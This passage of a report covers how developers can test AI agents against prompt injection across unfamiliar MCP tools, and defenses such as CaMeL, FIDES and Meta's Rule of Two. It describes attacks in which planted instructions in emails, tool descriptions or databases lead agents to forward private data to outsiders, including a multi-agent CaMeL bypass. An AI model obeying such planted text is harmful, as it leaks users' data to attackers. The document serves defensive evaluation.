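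Testers could reuse attacks that worked through familiar tools to see whether they also work through the held-out ones. They could also have people or programs develop new attacks by practising on the held-out tools, which would show how an agent would fare once criminals began targeting a new connector. The new attacks matter more for a claim made at launch, because an attacker who targets payment services has no reason to reuse text written for email.

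The developer also has to check that each attack could have succeeded. It should confirm that the agent read the planted text, as Anthropic does by selecting browser environments in which the model always sees the attack. It should then have the user directly request the same action with harmless data. If the agent can't complete that request, the scenario measures its competence with the tool rather than its resistance to the attack, and the developer should leave the scenario out of the rate.

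Running each test with the product safeguards off and then on would show whether the model's own resistance, the safeguards, or both carry over to untested tools. The model might resist injected instructions from any source while the probes work only on formats they have seen, or the reverse might be true. Anthropic's probes had uneven effects in coding and on the desktop, which suggests that such differences occur in practice.

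Cost is the most serious practical objection. The design requires five versions of the safeguards, four that each leave out three families and one that includes them all. Companies can probably afford this for probes, classifiers and standing instructions, but few would repeat a large model's safety training five times. A cheaper version would rotate the held-out families for the added safeguards and use a single split for the model. The developer would then have no included rate for the model on its held-out families, and would have to judge from similar families how much of any weakness came from unfamiliarity.

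Perfect separation between training and test tools is also impossible, because a large model has probably read public documentation for Gmail and Jira before its safety training begins. The developer can add a few invented services that have no public documentation, or tools released after the model finished training. OpenAI did something similar when it built several of Astra's alignment tests after training was complete. Newly released tools are less useful for this if they are only another mail connector or issue tracker.

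If the differences were small for all twelve families, a developer would have evidence for extending an injection claim to ordinary tools it had not tested. The evidence would be weaker for a tool unlike those in any of the twelve families, and weaker still for a server written to deceive the model. Once the developer uses a bad result on a held-out family, such as payment services, to improve its safeguards, that family is no longer held out, and the next release needs a new one.

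## What testing a sample of tool combinations can show

A test on held-out families shows how an agent handles one unfamiliar tool at a time. But users connect several tools at once, and tools that are harmless alone can leak data together, so developers must also decide which combinations to test. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) call the space of possible unsafe interactions "unbounded" in *Who Tests the Testers?*. "Unbounded" can mean three things, and a method that addresses one may be useless against another.

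### Three meanings of "unbounded"

The simplest meaning is that there are too many combinations to list or test. The number is still finite, and we can learn a lot about a very large set from a good random sample, as pollsters do.

A second meaning is that the catalogue keeps growing. It contains a finite number of tools on any given day, but outsiders publish more before a developer has finished testing them. A sample drawn in March can't include a server first published in April.

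The third meaning is that an attacker may choose which case the agent faces, and will choose one where it fails, whatever the size of the catalogue. Even if a catalogue had only 20 tools and the agent were safe with 99% of their combinations, an attacker who could find and use the other 1% would succeed every time.

### Stein's census of 177,436 tools

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, has the most detailed count of public MCP tools. Stein searched GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star (a user's bookmark), then added servers from the Smithery registry, for a total of 73,338 candidates. A language model checked whether each one was an MCP server, and Stein kept only those whose documentation clearly listed their tools. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, or about nine per server.

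The catalogue grew from about 4,888 tools in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026. Monthly downloads rose from 80,000 to 14 million over the same period. Servers that can make payments increased from 47 to 1,578.

Stein also sorted the tools by what they let an agent do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Action tools' share of use rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because people installed more tools for controlling browsers and computers. (UK AISI's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same research, gives the starting share as 24%.) Servers that were mainly for software development and other IT work accounted for 90% of downloads.

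Stein measured use by downloads from two package registries, npm and PyPI, and could match downloads to only 3,854 of the servers. A download shows that somebody installed a server but not that an agent called it, and Stein counts one installation as one use of every tool on the server. The figures also leave out most remote connectors, including those that people add to a chatbot from its directory, so they are better evidence about programmers than about users of an assistant like the one in the example.

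*Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), from the AI company Cohere, reports 696,291 tools on 123,069 servers in May 2026, nearly four times as many tools as Stein found three months earlier. Most of the difference probably comes from a wider search, since Cohere combined seven directories and Stein left out projects without a star. Even Cohere's list contains only 85% of the servers in MCPZoo, an earlier collection of 56,053, and neither count includes servers that companies build for themselves and never publish. A developer therefore has no complete list of tools to sample from.

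Such a list may become harder to make. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. If agents start to write tools as they need them, many tools will exist only for a single session.

### Counting the configurations

A relatively small catalogue of 1,000 tools contains 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs and 1,000 × 999 × 998 / 6 = 166,167,000 triples. Triples matter because a data leak can require three abilities from three different tools.

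A tester can cover many combinations at once by connecting ten tools, which contain 45 pairs and 120 triples. Dividing the totals by these numbers gives the fewest configurations that could possibly cover everything:

| Catalogue | Pairs | Triples | Ten-tool configurations to cover every pair | To cover every triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tools | 499,500 | 166,167,000 | at least 11,100 | at least 1,384,725 |
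| Stein's 177,436 tools | 15.7 billion | 931 trillion | at least 350 million | at least 7.8 trillion |

Users normally add whole servers, so a developer could count combinations of servers instead of tools, but many would remain. Anthropic's directory had more than 950 servers in July 2026, and 950 servers form about 451,000 pairs and 142 million triples, close to the figures for 1,000 tools.

These minimums also assume that connecting a set of tools is enough to test every triple in it. But an agent given one task may call only three of the ten tools. If each task tests a single triple, the developer needs 166,167,000 tasks rather than 1,384,725.

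The order of the tools can also matter. Li and Gao found that when two tools had the same name, Cursor ran the first. Ten tools can appear in 3,628,800 orders, and varying the content they return and the attacks hidden in it multiplies the total again. Even with the order fixed, testing every set of three tools with ten kinds of planted text and 15 attempts at each would take at least 208 million runs. By comparison, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports that more than 400 people made just over 250,000 attempts on 13 models in a large public red-teaming competition.

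The number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of tools. Adding one tool to a catalogue of 1,000 creates 1,000 new pairs and 499,500 new triples. Stein's catalogue grew about 36-fold in 13 months, which multiplied the number of pairs by about 1,300 and the number of triples by about 48,000.

### Starting with the most popular tools

Developers can reduce the work by testing popular tools first. Stein identified "official" servers, which registered companies such as Stripe and GitHub publish themselves. These servers provide 8,469 tools, about 5% of the total, but account for more than half of downloads (45 million of 78 million).

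Office and administrative tools make up only about 1% of the downloads that Stein counted, so a developer who chose tools by download ranking might test dozens of programming tools before reaching a mail connector. A company that already has a similar product would do better to use its own records of which tools people connect.

Testing popular tools also covers a smaller share of combinations than of individual connections. Suppose the tested tools account for 90% of all the connections that users make. If a user picks ten tools independently, the chance that the developer has tested all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Users' choices aren't independent, and programmers tend to install the same tools, so the share of users whose tools have all been tested may be higher. It will still be lower than 90% unless the untested connections all belong to a few users.

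A tool's popularity does not predict whether an attacker will use it, because a server that an attacker has just published has no downloads, and a malicious user needs only one copy of it.

### One tool from each class

Developers can also group tools by what the tools can do and test one from each group. Software testers call such a group an *equivalence class*, because they assume that if one member works, the rest will too. Classifying tools by the three abilities behind a leak gives eight classes, since a tool may have or lack each ability. Eight classes form only 28 pairs and 56 triples, which a developer could test in an afternoon.

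This is a sensible way to find combinations that need attention, but it relies on the doubtful assumption that combinations with the same abilities behave alike. All ten chains that Zhao and colleagues tested with real servers had the same three abilities, yet some leaked in most of their runs and one never leaked. A tester who picked that one to represent the class would have concluded that the whole class was safe.

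Sorting the tools is also difficult. When Stein asked people with advanced degrees to check how a model had sorted tools into perception, reasoning and action, they agreed with it on 81% of them. They agreed 72% of the time on whether a server gave narrow access, such as to one company's data, or general access, such as to the whole web. A developer that sorted 1,000 tools this way could easily put a hundred or more in the wrong class.

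Chen and colleagues found that a test set can miss many failures even when the tools stay the same. Their system, SafeAudit, took 12 environments from three existing safety benchmarks and worked as follows:

1. A language model listed sequences of tool calls that a real user might trigger, and ways in which each could go wrong.
2. It turned these into 500 test cases per environment, varying the user's job, situation and instructions.
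3. A language model wrote a safety rule for each case in the original benchmark, and the researchers reduced these to a short list.
4. They added the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time and counted the new cases that remained unsafe after the last rule.

With GPT-4o mini as the agent, between 12.8% and 78.0% of the new cases were still unsafe. With GPT-5, the range was 6.6% to 13.4% in five environments. In one failure, a user asked the agent to reply to an invoice and use the payment link from the same email. The agent replied to the right email but took the link from a different one.

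SafeAudit looks for cases likely to go wrong, so these percentages don't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use. They do show that fixing every failure in a benchmark can leave many others in the same environment. The share of uncovered cases rose as Chen and colleagues generated more tests, then levelled off. This may be only because the generator could not produce new kinds of test, so it doesn't establish that few kinds of failure remain.

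### Combinatorial interaction testing

Engineers have faced similar numbers of combinations in ordinary software for decades. In the 2004 paper *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo studied how many conditions must occur together to trigger a fault. For example, if a microwave oven fails only when the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes, the fault involves two conditions.

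They analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, 97% of the faults involved at most two conditions. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures. No failure in any of the systems needed more than six conditions. *Our Research Program*, from NIST, the US standards institute where Kuhn works, reports that later studies of thousands of failures found the same limit in all or nearly all cases.

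If no fault needs more than, say, four conditions to occur, a tester can include every set of four conditions in at least one test instead of trying every complete combination. This takes fewer tests because each one contains many such sets. The method is called *combinatorial interaction testing*. A system with 20 inputs and ten possible values for each has 10²⁰ complete combinations. According to Kuhn and colleagues, 180 tests can cover every pair of values, and about 20,000 may cover every set of four.

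To apply interaction testing to an agent, a developer could treat each kind of tool as an input and each product as a value. A catalogue of 1,000 tools might consist of 20 kinds, such as mail and issue trackers, with 50 products in each. If every test connects one product of each kind, covering all pairs takes at least 50² = 2,500 tests, and covering all triples takes at least 50³ = 125,000. Kuhn and colleagues recommend covering sets of four to six, and for sets of six the minimum rises to 50⁶, or 15.6 billion. With five representative products of each kind, it drops to 5⁶ = 15,625. Interaction testing therefore becomes practical only after the developer has reduced the catalogue by some other method, and the weaknesses of that method then affect the results. This design also never connects two mail tools at once, so it would miss conflicts between them.

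Language models fit the method's assumptions poorly. Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events, and an agent's behaviour depends on what it has already read and done. The method also needs inputs with a limited number of values, so testers must first divide any continuous input into a finite set, as *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) explains. A developer can divide planted instructions into ten types, but an attacker can keep rewording the text within one type until one version works.

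An agent may also fail in only some runs of the same test. Ordinary software usually fails every time the triggering conditions occur, so one test is enough. But if a combination of tools leaks data in 10% of runs, a single test will miss the leak 90% of the time. A tester would have to run it 29 times to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak, which would turn 2,500 tests into 72,500.

It is also unclear how many conditions an agent failure involves. A single failure can depend on at least six: three abilities, the wording of the planted text, the user's request and the approval setting. The model also reads the descriptions of tools it never calls, so any connected tool might influence the result. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* discusses whether tools from different developers will hinder one another when the same agent can use them all.

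Researchers already use interaction testing on machine-learning systems. According to *TestifAI* (2026), which applies combined distortions to a model's inputs, the approach assumes that most failures involve only a few factors. *STELLAR* (2026), a system for finding failures in language-model applications, uses four-way testing as a baseline because covering all of its features is infeasible.

The method is still a good way to spread a limited number of tests over many combinations. But the six-condition limit comes from records of failures in ordinary software. A developer would need similar records for agents before treating a pass on every triple as nearly equivalent to a pass on every combination.

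### Tools simulated by a language model

Connecting real services is slow because somebody has to create accounts, add data and reset everything after each run. A tester can instead have a second language model read a tool's description and make up the results. ToolEmu, an early system of this kind, had GPT-4 simulate 311 tools in 144 test cases. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that ToolEmu took about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours for a real sandbox (an isolated test environment). At those rates, testing 11,100 configurations one at a time would take about 116 days with simulated tools and about ten years with real ones.

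Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found could happen in the real world. The other 31.2% were false alarms, which take up some of a developer's time but don't harm users. The 68.8% figure doesn't show how many real failures the simulation missed, and those matter much more for a claim that an agent is safe.

Later simulators are more accurate in some respects. *SynthTools* (2025) compared its simulator with 20 tools whose behaviour was fixed by a program, and the results matched in 151 of 161 calls, or 94%. Most of the errors concerned the order of checks, such as whether a tool verifies the login before or after the inputs. But if each call independently had a 94% chance of being right, all the results in a ten-call task would be right only 54% of the time.

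*Gecko* (2026) compared real and simulated tools on whole tasks. A language model judged whether an agent had completed each task, based on records from the real or simulated tools. It correctly identified 96.7% of the successes with real tools and 91.3% with simulated ones, and 87.5% of the failures with both. These results are encouraging for tests of competence, but *Gecko* didn't measure whether an attack that works with simulated tools also works with real ones.

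Error messages are a particular weakness of simulated tools. *MCP-Persona* (2026) used 50 records of real calls to test simulations of 14 tools from Lark, a suite of workplace applications. A simulator given only the documentation returned generic errors instead of the real server's specific codes and formats. One that had also learned from the tools' actual behaviour produced responses roughly three times as similar to the real ones. Li and Gao's attacks worked more often through error messages than through tool descriptions, so a simulator with generic errors would poorly reproduce what may be the more effective route for an attack.

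A simulator also treats the tool's description as accurate. Given the description of postmark-mcp, it would have shown the email going to the intended recipient but not the hidden copy going to the attacker, because that was only in the code. Testers can instruct a simulator to behave maliciously, but this only tests attacks they have already thought of.

Some safety tests still use simulated tools. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for agents, simulates every tool call, and *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests how reliably language models can simulate real environments. In the survey by Li and colleagues, only five of 40 agent-safety benchmarks ran real tools in isolated containers or used live systems. More realistic benchmarks consistently reported more unsafe behaviour than less realistic ones that covered similar risks. The benchmarks also differed in their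 tasks and scoring, so realism may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is a good reason not to treat a clean result from simulated tools as conclusive.

### What a test without failures proves

A developer that can't test every combination can test a random sample. Suppose it runs one scenario in each of *n* randomly chosen user configurations and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 3/*n*.

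This "rule of three" dates from 1983. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies it to tests of AI models. An upper limit of 1% requires 299 clean trials, 0.1% requires 2,995 and 0.01% requires 29,956.

The formula doesn't depend on the number of possible configurations, so three thousand random draws give the same 0.1% upper bound on the failure rate whether the catalogue has a million combinations or a trillion. Random sampling therefore handles the first meaning of "unbounded" very well, as long as the claim is about how often failures happen, not whether any combination fails.

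The draws have to be random and independent, and in practice they rarely are. Attacks on the same configuration tend to succeed or fail together, so a developer who runs 25 attacks on each of 120 configurations has fewer than 3,000 independent trials. Kaur describes a standard correction, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials in each group and *ρ* measures how similar their results are. With *m* = 25 and a modest *ρ* of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 3,000 trials then count as about 880 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%. If every attack on a configuration had the same result, the developer would effectively have only 120 trials and a limit of 2.5%.

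Attacks that build on one another provide even less evidence. Kaur, who works at the security company APIsec, argues that an expert who makes a hundred attempts, adjusting each one based on the last, has carried out only one trial. By that count, Anthropic's test, in which no attacks succeeded across 129 browser environments, amounts to at most 129 trials. Even if the environments were a random sample of what users do, the failure rate could be as high as 2.3%.

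The result also weakens as the catalogue of tools grows. Suppose a developer has shown that at most 0.1% of its users' configurations fail, and a month later 5% of users have connected a tool that didn't exist at the time of the test. The sample contains no information about those users' configurations. All of them could fail, so the upper limit on the overall failure rate rises to about 5.1%. The developer can lower it again by testing a new sample, so this kind of claim needs a date and a schedule for retesting.

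Before launch, users haven't connected any tools yet, so the developer has to guess which ones they will use, perhaps based on an earlier product, and the limit is only as reliable as that guess.

### When the attacker picks the configuration

The rule of three does not bound the risk when an attacker chooses the configuration, because the attacker needs to find only one combination that fails. If a random sample of 3,000 three-tool combinations from a catalogue of 1,000 tools produces no failures, the failure rate is probably no higher than 0.1%. At that rate, 166,167 combinations would still fail.

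According to Kaur, a test that finds no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for the set of cases the tester sampled from. It sets no limit for a different set of cases without a further assumption linking the two. The failures may all be in cases that the tester almost never samples and the attacker always uses.

An attacker's control over the combination of tools depends on who the attacker is. A malicious user can connect anything, including a server written for the attack. An outsider who sends hostile emails can't control which tools the recipients have, but if they send the same email to a million people and the attack works on 0.1% of the recipients' configurations, it could still claim up to 1,000 victims. An outsider who publishes a popular connector can also design it to work well with another tool that many of its users probably have.

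The planted text can make more difference than the choice of tools. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports an experiment with AgentDojo, an open-source test that simulates office work, travel booking, the messaging service Slack and banking. The strongest existing attack succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks for that model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on other office tasks. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which had different tools.

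That model is from 2024, and the percentages don't describe current models. But the experiment shows how wrong a developer could be if it picked its test attacks at random from a list of old ones. It also suggests that an attacker may not need to know exactly which tools a target has.

Testers can respond by searching for failures as an attacker would. To interpret a search that finds nothing, the developer needs to know how often such a search succeeds against unsafe systems and how often against safe ones. Kaur gives the example of a red-teaming campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. If it instead succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of safe ones, a failure cuts the odds by only a third. A high success rate against unsafe systems is not enough to make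 a campaign informative.

To measure these rates, a developer needs a system it knows is unsafe. It could add, say, 20 leaky combinations of tools to a test catalogue without telling the red team, then count how many the team finds. If the team finds only two, its failure to find any other leaks is very weak evidence that there are none. Finding 19 would make that evidence much stronger, at least for leaks of the kind the developer planted. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build reference models with known dangerous abilities, but that almost none report how often their tests detect those abilities.

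### Repeated attempts

Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. The same calculation shows how much a clean test leaves open:

| Clean independent trials | Upper limit per attempt | Chance of a success within 200 attempts, at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 87% |
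| 600 | 0.5% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 18% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2% |

A developer would need about 11,700 trials without a successful attack to promise that an attacker has at most a 5% chance of succeeding within 200 attempts. Each trial would have to use attacks as good as the real attacker's.

Real attempts often aren't independent. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) notes that an attacker changes the prompt after each failure, which can make later attempts more likely to succeed. But some configurations may resist an attack no matter how many times someone tries it. When CAISI tried five malicious tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every scenario had an independent 57% chance on each attempt, the rate after 25 attempts would have been almost 100%, so some scenarios must have been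 much harder to attack than others.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) shows that this variation determines how fast the risk grows with repeated attempts. A model that looks robust after one attempt can quickly become vulnerable, and the ranking of two attack methods can reverse. A developer therefore can't calculate the risk after 200 attempts from the average risk of a single attempt.

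As with refusal rates, the same average can arise in two ways. An average attack success rate of 0.5% could mean that every configuration has a 0.5% chance of failing on each attempt, or that one configuration in 200 always fails and the rest never do. In the second case, the first attack on anyone using a failing configuration would succeed.

A simple test can distinguish the two cases. If a developer tries the attack once on each of 10,000 configurations, it should succeed about 50 times in either case. The developer can then repeat the attack a few times on those 50 configurations. If it succeeds again on nearly all of them, the problem lies in particular combinations, which the developer can look for and block. If it succeeds again on almost none, every configuration is slightly vulnerable, and limiting how many attempts an attacker gets would help more.

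## Protections that hold whatever tool is connected

Tests on samples measure how often an agent fails, but the results become less reliable whenever somebody publishes a new tool or a better attack. A developer might avoid this problem by enforcing restrictions in the host. Every tool call passes through the host, so its rules also apply to tools that nobody has tested.

A model trained to ignore planted instructions will tend to ignore them, but a developer can only find out how strong that tendency is by attacking the model and counting failures. A rule in ordinary code can be checked by reading the code. For example, if the host refuses to send mail to anyone outside the user's contacts, a programmer can verify that it does so for every message. An attacker can't get around the rule by rewording the planted instructions, and has to find a mistake in the code or in the assumptions behind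 it.

Several designs guarantee, roughly, that if the host enforces a particular rule and every tool has the correct labels, untrusted data cannot cause certain types of call, such as sending mail or making a payment. The labels record which data comes from people the user has no reason to trust, and often also who may read that data.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, separates planning from reading. One model, the planner, sees the user's request but no tool results. A second, quarantined model reads the results but can't call tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design with an email task. If the user asks the example assistant to find this week's complaints in the mailbox and file an issue for each, CaMeL would work like this:

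1. The planner reads the request and the tool descriptions and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program searches the mail, asks the quarantined model for a title and summary of each message, and calls `create_issue` with the answer.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the search results in variables that the planner never reads.
3. The quarantined model reads each message and returns a title and summary.
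4. The interpreter records that these came from an email, and who may read them.
5. Before each call to `create_issue`, the interpreter checks this record against a policy. It might allow an issue in the team's private project but ask the user about one in a public project.

If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the latest invoices to a stranger, the assistant forwards nothing, because the planner never receives the email and its program has no line that sends mail. The instruction might still affect the quarantined model's output, but that model can only return text, such as a misleading summary.

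The checks in steps 4 and 5 are needed because an attacker can do harm without changing the plan. In Willison's example, a user asks for a document to go to Bob, whose address is in some meeting notes. If an attacker has put a different address in the notes, the same plan sends the document to the attacker. CaMeL records that the address came from the notes, so it can block its use or request the user's approval first.

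In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call CaMeL's guarantee *control-flow integrity*, meaning that the agent's tool calls must follow a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, including the tool descriptions. Data from tools can select a branch already in the plan but can't add one. Any guarantee about where data goes also depends on the policies.

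A plan with too many branches gives little protection by itself. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's simulated banking tasks. When the user told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, the planner wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose which tools the agent used. Attacks on this task succeeded in two trials with the policy checks off, but CaMeL blocked every attack in the rerun when the checks were on.

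The code that tracks data can also contain mistakes. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL marks a variable as secret if a branch that depends on secret data changes it, but not if the program skips that branch. A program can therefore leak a secret through a variable that stayed the same. CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is sound. Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and used a proof checker to show that the language satisfies a form of noninterference that still lets a program leak some information by whether it finishes. Developers who use the language must label data sources correctly and keep the checks on sensitive tools.

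CaMeL's guarantee also covers only one agent at a time, which matters because a connected tool may itself be an agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents: a coordinator, an agent that queried a database of job applicants, and an agent that sent messages. They planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The coordinator included the instruction in its request to the messaging agent, which treated it as a command from its user and sent the email.

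The researchers fixed this by passing untrusted data between agents through a separate channel. Averaged over five models, attacks in their multi-agent version of AgentDojo succeeded in 12.9% of test cases without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with the fix. But both agents have to follow the new protocol, and a host can't make a third-party server that runs its own model follow it.

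### FIDES

FIDES, a Microsoft design described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the planner see some tool results and revise its plan as it works. It attaches two labels to each piece of data. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and the confidentiality label can list the people who may read the data. Combined data inherits the restrictions of all its sources. If Ann, Bob and Carla may read one document and Bob, Carla and Dev may read another, only Bob and Carla may read a summary of both.

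FIDES would handle the complaints like this:

1. The host labels the body of each email as untrusted and replaces it with a variable name before the planner sees the result.
2. The planner asks an isolated model to summarise the variable. The summary goes into another variable, which inherits the labels.
3. The planner calls `create_issue` with the summary variable.
4. The host checks the call against its policies. One policy allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it came from trusted data. Another allows data to go only to people who may read it.

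The planner can also open a variable and read the email directly. Its context then becomes untrusted, and the host blocks consequential calls that require a trusted context. To avoid this, the planner can send the isolated model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email requests a meeting. A malicious email can still cause a wrong answer, but a single yes or no can't carry a new instruction to the planner.

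Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of tracking can enforce *explicit secrecy*, meaning secret data can't flow directly into anything an outsider can see. The guarantee doesn't cover what outsiders can infer from the agent's choice of calls. If the assistant files a public issue only when the mailbox contains a job offer, the issue reveals the offer even if the text doesn't mention it. The proof also assumes that the model is deterministic, and the design assumes that the user's messages, the models and the tool descriptions are trustworthy.

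The researchers tested FIDES and an ordinary agent on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o, with and without policy checks:

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks solved | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
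| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy checks stopped the remaining attacks. Under those checks, FIDES solved more tasks than the ordinary agent in every category except travel, because it hid data in variables. GPT-4o is an old model, and FIDES did better with the later o1.

The zeros mean only that no attack broke the policy. An attacker may still have influenced what the agent wrote. Under AgentDojo's own scoring, three attacks on FIDES with checks succeeded, but Costa and colleagues excluded cases in which the host had blocked the call, the policy allowed the action, or the attack only changed some text.

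### The Rule of Two

Meta proposed a simpler rule that doesn't track individual pieces of data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises that an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

These properties are close to Willison's three abilities, but the last property also covers actions that send nothing out, such as deleting files. If a task needs all three, the agent needs supervision by a person or another reliable check.

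A mail connector that can read and send has all three. Meta suggests several ways to remove one, such as reading mail only from trusted senders, or sending only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The example assistant has to read strangers' complaints in a private mailbox, so its host would have to restrict what it can write and send. Within a single session, the assistant could also browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens private files.

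This rule is easier to enforce than CaMeL or FIDES because the host needs labels only for the tools, not for every piece of data. When a user adds a connector that completes the set, the host can require approvals or ask the user to disconnect something. But the rule will restrict many harmless tasks, since it doesn't check whether private data is about to be sent anywhere.

### Least privilege and sandboxes

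*Least privilege* means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. For the complaints task, the assistant needs to read mail and create issues in one project, but not to send mail or delete issues. In the GitHub demonstration, an access token limited to the public repository would have prevented the leak, because the agent couldn't have read the private repositories.

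Progent enforces least privilege with rules about which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. Limiting permissions doesn't stop an attacker from misusing the ones the task needs. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares Progent with another defense, CaMeL, on the AgentDojo benchmark. Progent allowed 24 of 629 attacks and completed 59 of 97 ordinary tasks, while CaMeL allowed no attacks but completed only 29 of the tasks.

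A sandbox restricts which files and network addresses a program can use, whatever its code tries to do. It protects well against a hostile server running on the user's machine, which might otherwise read a private key, but it doesn't restrict a remote server. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring. This maintenance is greater in an open ecosystem, where users add capabilities all the time.

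### Labelling a new third-party tool

Correct labels are the hardest of the guarantee's conditions to meet when users can connect any tool. For the FIDES tests, Costa and colleagues wrote wrappers that labelled each tool's results, and marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. This is a reasonable way to test the mechanism, but developers don't have a list of the fields that attackers will use in a new connector.

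It is safer for the host to give every unknown tool the strictest labels than to rely on labels from the tool's author. The host would then treat all the tool's results as untrusted and private, and every call to the tool as a consequential action that sends data out. Meta suggests that tool authors might declare which of its three properties their tools have, but a hostile author will declare whatever gets the tool connected. Labels that are too strict make the agent less useful, but they don't break the guarantee as overly lenient ones would.

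Strict labels on tool results don't protect against hostile tool descriptions. CaMeL's planner reads the descriptions before it writes the program, so a description that tells it to copy every outgoing message to another address could become part of the plan. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) state in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such attacks are outside the scope of both CaMeL and FIDES. Signing a description would only show that nobody had altered it. Developers could write their own descriptions, but only for tools they have reviewed.

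In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) try to determine automatically what a tool does from its description, its interactions with the operating system, a trial run with simulated services and, if available, its source code. They then use logical rules to decide whether to admit, restrict or reject the tool. Other rules check each later call against the user's task, including combinations of calls such as reading sensitive files and then using the network.

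Ravindran and Deochake tested the system on eight open-source tools and eight malicious versions with the same descriptions. Without the source code, it rejected six of the malicious tools and restricted the other two, but it also restricted all eight harmless ones. With the source code, it rejected seven malicious tools and two harmless ones and restricted the rest. Eight malicious tools are too few to show much about how the system would perform on a catalogue of thousands. The system also correctly judged all 20 test scenarios for individual calls and workflows, but Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios together with the rules.

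This approach should work best for programs that a developer can run and inspect, because the operator of a remote server can keep the code private and behave well during the trial.

### Data that a server properly receives

The host can't control what a server does with the data it receives. Suppose a user asks the assistant to email an invoice to a customer through postmark-mcp, the package whose author secretly copied every message to another address. The request comes from the user and the recipient is correct, so CaMeL and FIDES would both allow the call. The package's author would still get the invoice, even though no untrusted data influenced the agent.

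Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, use the term *tool integrity* to mean that a tool does only what its interface and documentation declare. They conclude that neither CaMeL nor Progent provides it, because both assume that tools are trustworthy.

A host can reduce this risk by treating a server's operator as a reader of everything the server receives. FIDES's confidentiality rule would then stop the assistant from sending an invoice to an unknown formatting tool whose operator isn't allowed to read it. But a mail service has to receive the mail it delivers, so its users still have to trust it.

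### Harm through text alone

The quarantined model still reads hostile text and can be wrong about it. An email could lead it to leave a complaint out of the summary or to report that a manager has approved a refund. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could also require the contents of a call to be trusted. The assistant could then no longer do its task of filing summaries of strangers' emails.

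Qu and colleagues give a formal requirement for such cases. Let *q* be the user's question, *d* the untrusted data, and *J*(*q*, *d*) the agent's decision. If an attacker adds text *δ* that doesn't change the correct answer, the decision should stay the same:

*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

For example, an agent reviewing a paper shouldn't rate it higher because the paper calls itself the best in its field. CaMeL can't enforce this, because a biased review involves no forbidden tool call. A developer has to measure how well the model resists such text.

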